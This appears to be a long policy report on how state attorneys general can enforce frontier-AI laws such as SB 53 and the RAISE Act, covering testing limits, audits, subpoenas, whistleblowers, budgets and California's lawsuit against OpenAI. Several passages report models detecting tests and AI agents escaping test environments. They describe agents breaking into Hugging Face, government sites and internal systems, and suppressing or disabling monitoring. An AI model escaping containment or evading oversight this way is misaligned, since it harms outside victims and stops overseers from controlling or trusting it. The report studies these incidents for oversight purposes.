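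The point about hidden properties is much stronger. If a model can recognize a test and behave differently in it, good behavior in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers distinguished test settings from real use. Defenders of behavioral testing could argue that regulators already accept probabilistic evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions they operate in, while frontier AI has no comparable limits yet. Their answer is fair for claims that a property is absent. They agree that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias.

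They also agree that behavioral tests can show that a capability is present. This helps an attorney general, who usually has to prove that a company's statement was false. If a company says that its model cannot help with a biological weapon and a qualified tester gets that help, a black-box test may be enough. If the tester fails, the state has no case on that ground, but the company's claim remains unproven. The limits of testing therefore matter more to an official who must certify that a model is safe than to one who must show that a developer misled the public.

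How much examining a model's internals would add is uncertain. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer would back a safety claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects the relevant property;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the behavior changes;
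- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment that kept the weights sealed. Under the proposal, a probe would have to score at least 0.95 on examples of concealment that it had not seen before. Goyal and colleagues found an average of 0.67 on new kinds of lies, which suggests that 0.95 would be difficult to reach, although they used different probes and examples. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler parts of the trial are feasible now for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they consider the full version out of reach for the largest models.

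The most serious objection to the trial, which the people proposing it raise themselves, is that it might replace weak behavioral evidence with equally weak internal evidence that looks more scientific. They reply that three independent methods are harder to fool than one, and that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers to prove less. Until someone runs the trial, an attorney general would be unwise to build a case on whether a model has a hidden objective. It would be safer to ask which tests the company ran and what it knew about their limits.

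### Models used only inside the company

Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors may notice a problem in a released model, but they don't see a model that only a company's own staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that such models may also be more dangerous than the public versions. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. A state that tested the public version would learn little about the internal models.

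Internal models also change without a release date to mark when. Staff can retrain a model on company data, connect it to new tools and create several variants of it. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but the company doesn't have to disclose any of the modifications if its own criteria treat each one as minor.

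SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address developers' internal use of their models, but they give officials little information about it. Kwon and Casper note that officials get summaries of the developers' risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and have no way to verify the summaries. Both laws also require developers to review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. New York's register will identify the developers but won't list their internal models.

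In Illinois, as in California and New York, developers will send the summaries to a separate agency rather than directly to the official who can sue. The Illinois recipient will be the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Outsiders learned about an internal OpenAI model by accident, when agents reached Hugging Face's servers and the company noticed the attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would probably have had to rely on a disclosure by OpenAI or one of its employees. Kwon and Casper warn against depending on employees, who must recognize the problem, understand that the law covers it and accept a risk to their careers.

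Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem: regulators need information to show that a law covers a company, but cannot demand that information until they have shown that the law applies. Their main example is a proposed federal law. The problem is probably smaller for the state laws, because few companies have both a frontier model and $500 million in revenue, and most of those are well known. A state attorney general is likely to have more trouble working out which of a company's internal models to ask about than identifying the company.

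### Training data summaries under AB 2013

Checking a description of training data is harder still. AB 2013 requires developers to state, for example, the approximate size of their datasets and whether the data include personal information. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the required statements are too general for anyone to verify from the model alone.

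Suppose a developer says it trained a model on no copyrighted books. A tester might try to make the model reproduce a page from a novel. If it fails, the novel may still have been in the training data, because models do not repeat everything they have learned. Even if it succeeds, that would not prove the novel was in the data. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages word for word although the passages were not in their training data. To check the developer's claim, the state would need the data itself or a witness who knew what was in it.

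Other facts about data leave no trace in a model. Questioning the model won't show whether a company bought a license, obtained people's consent or paid its data workers what it claimed, but contracts and payment records would. Shen and colleagues expect that regulators would often have to wait for complaints from data owners, vendors or workers who know a disclosure is wrong.

They describe an "enforcement gap" between legal duties and the means of securing compliance. AB 2013 does not provide for audits, and they expect public lawsuits under the Unfair Competition Law to require a lot of resources from a state government with little AI expertise. The act also sets no standard format for companies' summaries, so officials cannot easily compare them.

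Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up for gaps in public enforcement. A novelist who sued under the Unfair Competition Law would have to show a financial loss from the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing a loss from the use of her book. She also could not collect civil penalties, so she would have more reason to sue for copyright infringement. Developers therefore have a motive to disclose as little as possible, since an honest summary could help copyright owners sue them. Shen and colleagues think some companies may rationally prefer to break AB 2013.

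The paper supports its pessimism with the history of American food labels. The Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. The comparison fits AB 2013, which covers small developers as well as large ones, better than SB 53, which covers a handful of companies. In one respect it understates the difficulty of enforcing AB 2013, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food but has no equivalent way to measure what data went into a model.

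Shen and colleagues recommend a standard form, one responsible agency with enough resources, and help for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret the disclosures. A standard form would cost the least and would let officials see quickly who had left something out, but not whether the answers were true.

### Auditors in place of state experts

A state without its own experts could require developers to hire outside ones, as Illinois has chosen to do. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations. The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

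An auditor with access to contracts and logs could check many claims that the public cannot. For example, the auditor could ask to see the results from the company that promised outside testing for biological weapons. But the audit measures a company against its own framework, so vague promises make it easier to pass. The audit also appears to leave out duties elsewhere in the act, such as incident reporting. And auditors have no methods for detecting hidden goals beyond those researchers already have.

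Illinois's attorney general will receive the audit report with redactions. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, *IL SB0315* (2026), the act sets rules on auditors' access to information and on publishing the results, and it exempts some information from the state's public records law. If a redaction covers the evidence of a broken promise, the office will have to use its investigative powers to see it. A report that the developer failed to comply would still give the attorney general a reason to investigate. In the other two states, no document is guaranteed to provide one.

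New York considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written before the 2026 amendments, lists an annual independent audit among the act's requirements. Developers would have had to publish a redacted summary report and submit one to the state's homeland security division. The alert mixes features of different versions of the bill, so it is weak evidence of which version contained the audit duty. New York does not now require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as having "no analog in California or New York law", and Morrison Foerster draws the same contrast.

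In California, Governor Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to hire one to develop or deploy a model. A company that hires one may pay market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

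SB 813 gives the attorney general no role. Every year, designated organizations must report their methods, funding and governance to the agency and the legislature, but the act does not require them to report their findings about particular companies. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That provision covers claims of harm, so it may not apply when the state seeks a penalty for a false statement that harmed nobody.

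The companion bill, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the official digest, describes a public registry the agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it would apply to auditors hired by companies to check their compliance with SB 53.

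Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The agency can investigate an auditor's misconduct, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the attorney general. The attorney general may therefore learn about a dishonest auditor but not receive an honest auditor's report that a developer broke its promises. The agency estimated that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final version lets the agency charge registration fees.

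All these arrangements raise doubts about the auditor's independence. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the next year, so the auditor has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Even an outside investigator whose competence nobody doubts can depend heavily on the developer, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free, according to a press report in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model they used for the analysis came from the same family as one that took part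 in the attack.

Two California bills partly address the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their auditors. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result and requires the agency to consider whether an organization is free from control by the company it assesses. It also requires procedures for suspending or removing organizations with conflicts of interest. AB 1405 bars auditors from having financial ties that would impair their objectivity and from seeking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier, stricter draft banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Supporters of paid audits can add that public companies also pay their financial auditors, and that a developer may show very little to an auditor it distrusts.

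These rules should prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again. A state could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor and charging the developer. Making developers pay for oversight would not be new, since New York's law will require large frontier developers to share the cost of administering it. But a state that chose auditors would need staff who could tell a good auditor from a bad one.

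## How investigations start and what they can compel

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, attorneys general will usually first learn of a possible violation from a tip, a news story or a victim's complaint. They can then use investigative subpoenas to get the relevant records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used them on OpenAI in 2026. When he sued the company on 16 November, he was still complaining that it had given him very little.

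### How an office learns of a problem

Incident reports ought to be the most direct source of information, because the developer knows most about what happened. But the developer decides whether an event must be reported, and California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services rather than the attorney general.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came to light because the victim noticed it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A victim like this is a valuable witness because it has its own logs and engineers who can explain them, so the state can get evidence without depending on the developer. But it may prefer to keep quiet, to avoid alarming customers or because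 it does business with the developer. And Hugging Face could show what the agents did on its servers, but not what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

Watchdog groups can compare a developer's promises with its published reports and file complaints, as the Midas Project did twice against OpenAI in 2026. The state pays nothing for this work, and the complaints include much of the legal argument. But they lack internal records, and the attorney general has no duty to act on them. Nolan wrote in February that the group's first complaint might become a precedent-setting test of SB 53. Neither complaint is known to have led to a case under the act.

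### What employees can report

Some violations, such as a false claim about a test that never took place, may be visible only to insiders. SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Developers also may not adopt a policy or contract that prevents such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee whose belief was reasonable but mistaken is still protected.

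An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she was dismissed and shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases. The court can also make the company pay her legal fees.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. An attorney general might find these records more useful than a tip. For example, if executives read in March that an outside test had not taken place, and the company announced in April that it had, the company would struggle to argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

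The main criticism of these rules is that they protect too few people. They cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". At the developer that falsely claimed outside experts had tested its model for help with biological weapons, an accountant who noticed that the experts never sent an invoice would not qualify. Nor would the experts, because they are not employees. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The narrow definition may also deter people who do qualify, since an engineer with mixed duties cannot be sure she is covered until a court decides.

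California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, fills part of the gap. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about what she reasonably believes is a violation of law. The accountant would be protected if she reported the false claim about testing, because making that claim would violate SB 53. She would not have the same protection for reporting dangerous but legal conduct, and a vague framework may leave a lot of dangerous conduct legal. The statute would not cover the outside experts either.

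New York's general statute, Labor Law section 740, is broader. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have better protection than one who does the same work in California.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report safety concerns and offered them a confidential portal. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so a case about earlier conduct would have to rest on another law. The office could still use the tips to decide which companies to watch once the act is in force. A portal is easy to set up, but someone has to read the tips and work out which are serious. Confidentiality also has practical limits. If only four people attended a meeting, the company may guess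 who reported it as soon as the office subpoenas the minutes.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report on the disclosures the office has reviewed from covered employees. The report can include only anonymized and aggregated information. It should show how much employees use the channel, but a low number could mean that developers are complying, or that their employees are afraid, unaware of the channel or not covered. Because the act covers so few companies, the office may also have to leave out most of the detail to protect its sources.

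### What a subpoena can demand

California's attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas under Government Code sections 11180 to 11191 to demand documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The office does not need a judge's permission or have to show that anyone has broken the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court accepted that a federal agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. California courts have applied the same reasoning to state investigations.

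In the invented case, the attorney general's office might subpoena the developer for the experts' contract and results, drafts of the transparency report, and messages sent about the test between two dates. It might also ask who worked on the report, so that its lawyers know whom to question. It could subpoena the experts separately, since they have less reason to protect the developer. It could also ask the developer for the unredacted framework, since SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted material for five years.

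The company's lawyers usually respond by asking for more time and a narrower request. The two sides negotiate, and the company hands over documents in batches. If the negotiations fail, the company can object, most commonly on the grounds that the request is too broad or seeks trade secrets or privileged material.

A demand for "all communications about model safety" could cover millions of messages, and a company would reasonably call it too broad. The legal test is not strict, however. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court asked whether the agency had authority to make the inquiry, whether the demand was definite enough, and whether the information was reasonably relevant. A carefully drafted subpoena should pass. But a lawyer who does not know how an AI company records its tests may ask for far too much, or may ask for "test reports" and miss the evaluation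 logs that contain the evidence.

Developers are also likely to argue that their training methods and test results are trade secrets. California law recognizes a privilege for trade secrets, except where the privilege would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Courts can often resolve the dispute by letting the state see the material under confidentiality rules, and the Government Code already restricts officials from disclosing what they learn through these subpoenas. Investigators should seldom need a company's most valuable secret, its model weights, because most violations of SB 53 concern what staff did or wrote.

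Attorney-client privilege is a stronger objection because it lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, however much the state needs them. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a test log by emailing it to a lawyer. But companies often have lawyers direct the internal review after a serious incident, and the resulting report may be privileged even if it is the clearest account of what went wrong. The state would then have to reconstruct the events from logs and interviews.

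If the company still refuses, the attorney general can petition the superior court. A judge orders the company to explain its refusal, hears the objections, and can then order it to comply in whole or in part. A company that disobeys that order can be held in contempt of court. Until then, a company that refuses mainly pays legal fees and loses goodwill, but it may delay the state's investigation by months.

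Other states have similar powers. New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas under Executive Law section 63(12), which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business as well as fraud. That should include repeated violations of the RAISE Act, though the office might have to argue that a single late incident report is enough. Many of the witnesses New York and Illinois would need live in California, which makes them harder to reach. A state can usually compel a developer that does business there to respond, but it may need help from a court in another state to compel a former employee who lives there.

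### How discovery differs after filing

Once the state sues, it can use discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. In California, the state can demand documents starting ten days after it serves the complaint, and the company normally has 30 days to respond. The state can also require the company to admit or deny specific facts. If the company refuses, the state can go to the judge in the existing case instead of starting a new proceeding. If the company defies a discovery order, the judge can fine it, treat a disputed fact as proven or, in an extreme case, rule against it on the whole lawsuit.

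But discovery also gives the company rights against the state. OpenAI, for example, can demand the evidence behind the state's claims and question the state's expert witnesses. Filing early also commits an office to a public account of the case before it has seen the best evidence. With an investigative subpoena, the office can gather evidence before it sues and close the matter quietly if it finds nothing.

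### The investigation of OpenAI

By early September 2026, California attorney general Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an e-commerce news site's summary of Politico's reporting, notes that he was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. According to Shopifreaks, Bonta said he was also watching whether other AI companies were obeying state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

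Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that he made it public on 1 October, which may be why some accounts date it to October. The complaint refers to "subpoenas", so there was more than one.

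The state sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court about two months later. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, but deliberately removed safeguards while testing them. OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled these tests. According to the California Attorney General, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources.

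IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The state further alleges that agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). But IBTimes UK cautions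 that these were cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. How serious they were depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, which might include both an agent visiting a forbidden website and an agent breaking into a hospital's records.

If the allegation is accurate, the state obtained this figure through its investigation, not through SB 53's incident reports. The act makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report most or all of the 80 cases. The attorney general's ordinary investigative powers were more useful than the transparency law for obtaining this kind of information.

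### The dispute over stonewalling

California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says the company handed over "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", and it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

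OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state counters the claim about severity by citing the June intrusion in Australia, which involved a government health statistics portal.

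Both accounts of the investigation could be partly true, since a company can give several briefings and still withhold the documents the state needs to check them. Two months is a short time for a large company to answer a broad subpoena, so a slow start alone would not prove obstruction. Still, a company that can count more than 80 losses of control presumably has a list of them, and producing it should not take months. OpenAI could have a better reason for withholding the list if lawyers compiled it as part of legal advice, but the incidents themselves would not be privileged.

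The state does not appear to have asked a court to enforce its subpoenas before it sued. It gained access to discovery by suing, without first having to win a separate court dispute over the subpoenas. A court may still have to decide many of the same objections.

KPBS also reports an accusation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If the company did this through a policy or contract that stopped covered employees from going to the attorney general, it may also have violated SB 53's whistleblower rules. General pressure not to complain would be harder to bring under those rules.

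### Two legal claims and the place of SB 53

The caption of the complaint names two legal bases, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and Civil Code section 3494, which concerns public nuisance.

To prove a fraudulent practice under the UCL, the state must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive them. The state points to OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that the company did not do either adequately and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI could respond that it described its general practices accurately and never promised that they would always work.

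It is unclear whether the state also relies on SB 53. The complaint's caption and introduction do not name the act, and press accounts describe only the UCL and nuisance claims. But the state could cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice under the UCL without listing the act in the caption. It would be premature to call the lawsuit the first enforcement of SB 53.

The allegations resemble two of the four violations SB 53 penalizes: making misleading statements and failing to follow a framework. But Bonta had good reasons to prefer the UCL. Under SB 53, a false statement must concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and the company can claim the good-faith exemption. The UCL has neither limit, and it expressly allows injunctions, which SB 53's penalty section does not mention. Under the UCL, the state can also argue that OpenAI's conduct was unfair without showing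 that the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious. A public nuisance is a harmful condition that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the benefits of unsafe testing to society don't outweigh the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and internet users.

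The state can find some support in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017). There, a California appeals court held that companies had helped create a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. This may be one reason Bonta stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly". But the paint was already on the walls of many homes, whereas much of the harm in the OpenAI case has not happened. OpenAI could argue that a risk of future hacking is not a nuisance, especially if it has since changed its testing. It could also cite the Oklahoma Supreme Court's 2021 refusal to apply nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids, although that decision does not bind a California judge.

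### What the state wants from the court

The state is asking for injunctions, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. KPBS describes the money as damages, but the complaint's title mentions only civil penalties and equitable relief, so the state does not appear to be seeking compensation for Hugging Face's losses.

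An injunction could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order the company to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Ho also thinks discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A settlement could also require OpenAI to publish more about the incidents, but the state would have to negotiate for that.

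The judge would also have to turn a general duty of care into specific instructions. An order to "monitor agents adequately" would leave the two sides arguing about what is adequate, while an order to use a particular monitoring method could be out of date within a year. The state will need technical advice to request an order that is precise but won't soon become outdated.

OpenAI has publicly replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. KPBS gives this claim some support, noting that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Selective enforcement is rarely a defense, because an attorney general may sue one company before another. But other developers' practices could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards.

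The state also built part of its case on OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers might decide to publish less as a result. SB 53 still requires them to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but not detailed accounts of most failures. An attorney general could reduce the problem by treating candid disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

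No court has ruled on the allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the lawsuit in his 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". California normally gives a defendant 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's formal response was not due before mid-December. OpenAI may first argue that the complaint fails as a matter of law even if every fact it alleges is true. That would test the nuisance claim in particular before either side had to prove anything at trial.

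### Actions by other states

Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reports. A preservation demand puts a company on notice that a lawsuit is possible, so that a court can later punish it for destroying evidence, but it does not make the company hand anything over. This is a sensible early step in an AI case because the most useful evidence may be logs that the company would otherwise routinely delete.

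The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition letter to the company about the same attack, possibly the same letter. The coalition says OpenAI may have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. Like California, these states do not need an AI transparency law because they can rely on general statutes. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

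Separate lawsuits concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI by mid-November and that the company issued a statement in response in October. The states allege that the chatbot harms children and deceives adults, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve it.

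In an early case of this kind, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He accuses them of ignoring safety warnings and letting a dangerous product reach millions of Floridians.

The ChatGPT cases are easier to start in one respect, because a parent can give an attorney general a copy of a child's conversations with the chatbot, which the office can read before it issues a subpoena. The office will still need internal records to show what OpenAI knew. In the Hugging Face case, the company holds even the basic list of incidents.

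## Technical staff, lawyers and money

An attorney general's office needs staff who can read the records a developer hands over and notice what is missing. California's governor proposed eight positions in the 2026–27 budget to enforce SB 53. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit for AI cases. The unit was still recruiting lawyers later that month, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

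### The budget for SB 53

California's attorney general runs the state's Department of Justice, which estimated the cost of SB 53 while it was still a bill. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the department expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff in the Consumer Protection Section, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department said it could not do the work without new funding.

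The governor later requested slightly more, with eight positions and $2.2 million for 2026–27, then $2.1 million a year (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). In May, the committee's staff recommended approving the request (*Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda*, 2026), and the California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved it.

The August 2025 estimate covered more work than the office was given. The draft at the time also required the attorney general to review every incident report, collect summaries of yearly audits from 2030 and update a key definition by regulation. The September amendments, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, removed all three tasks. The department still asked for eight positions, so its staff should have more time for investigations than the estimate assumed. But the estimate came almost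 a year before the Hugging Face attack and could not have accounted for a lawsuit like the one against OpenAI.

California Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026‑27 Budget* (2026) puts the whole department at 6,093 positions and $1.3 billion, of which $691 million is for legal services. The SB 53 team's eight positions are a tiny share of that staff, though the comparison understates the team's relative size because many of the other employees run crime databases, enforce firearms laws or do forensic work.

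A better comparison is a request in the same budget for a team to pursue illegal online gambling. The department wants $1.1 million a year for two attorneys, a legal secretary and some consultants. It expects them to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that ratio, eight people could handle roughly three to five cases at once, which would be respectable for a law that covers only a handful of companies. The real number is probably lower, because some of the eight will not be attorneys and a frontier developer can spend far more on its defense than a gambling site can. One case on the scale of the OpenAI lawsuit might occupy most of the team.

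The Office of Emergency Services would get two positions and $618,000 a year to set up channels for incident reports and for developers' confidential summaries of internal risks. Two people may be enough to handle the incident reports, since the narrow definition of a critical safety incident should keep their number low. Recognizing an evasive risk summary is a different task, and the budget request describes only a way to submit the summaries.

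The money for SB 53 would come from the General Fund, the state's main account, so the team would have to compete with schools and prisons for funding each year. California typically charges an industry fees to cover the full cost of regulating it, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, but SB 53, unlike New York's law, charges developers no fee. The office also warns that the state's deficits leave no room for new ongoing commitments from the General Fund.

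Fees could raise much more than the state now plans to spend. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analyzed a proposed ballot initiative that would create an AI commission and charge companies up to 0.5% of their California revenue. A company with $500 million in California revenue would pay up to $2.5 million a year, which is more than the department's whole request for SB 53. But a regulator funded by only a few companies could lose a large part of its income if one of them shrank or left the state.

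California also has a fund for consumer protection cases, but the state has borrowed most of it. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law go into this fund, and the attorney general can use it to pay for new investigations and lawsuits. The Senate committee reports that the fund lent $130 million to the General Fund in 2024–25 and $150 million in 2025–26. The committee projects that the balance will fall from $216 million to $1.9 million by 2026–27. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28 but has no deadline. SB 53's eight positions don't depend on the fund, but it exists to support cases like the OpenAI lawsuit.

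### The California program and New York's ASSET Unit

In February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that his office was building in-house expertise through a program on AI oversight, accountability and regulation. He also discussed the office's investigation of xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency that reported on the interview. So the program seems to cover AI cases generally, not just SB 53.

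The program's size is unclear. The Assembly's list of new spending for the department includes money for SB 53 and for AB 853, a law on disclosing AI-generated content, but has no separate item for the program. Bonta may be building it from existing staff and the positions he has requested for those two laws. The requests for the two laws total 12 positions and $3.4 million.

In 2025, legislators considered SB 69, which would require the department to designate a team for AI issues, recruit or train specialists, and work with universities and civil rights groups. California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) reports the department's estimate that the full program would need 28 positions and cost $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, including consultants to teach the department's own AI staff. The 12 positions for the two AI laws are fewer than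 half of those 28, although SB 69 also covered criminal law and other work that has little to do with frontier developers.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has created a separate AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise to the rest of the office. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit belongs to the Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. That bureau already handles privacy and online fraud, so the new lawyers can draw on its experience.

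The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). If so, Illinois has no equivalent, though its law takes effect on the same day as New York's. Neither Crowell & Moring nor Legal 500 gives the unit's headcount or budget. New York's fees on frontier developers may pay only for the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

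The unit's responsibilities already include New York's laws on companion chatbots, data security, intimate images and advertisements with AI-generated performers. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot will expect a quick answer, but individuals are unlikely to complain about a missing section in a frontier AI framework. A small unit that responds to complaints could easily spend most of its time on chatbots. James could prevent this by assigning a few people to work only on the RAISE Act.

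### Pay and the kind of expert a state needs

States cannot match what AI companies pay. California's SB 53 request averages $275,000 per position, but that has to cover benefits, office costs and consultants as well as salaries. In 2025, Anthropic's job advertisements for research engineers commonly listed salaries above $300,000, excluding stock. A state might still attract people who want to work in public service, or academics who can take a year's leave, but a developer might hire them away once they know how the state investigates.

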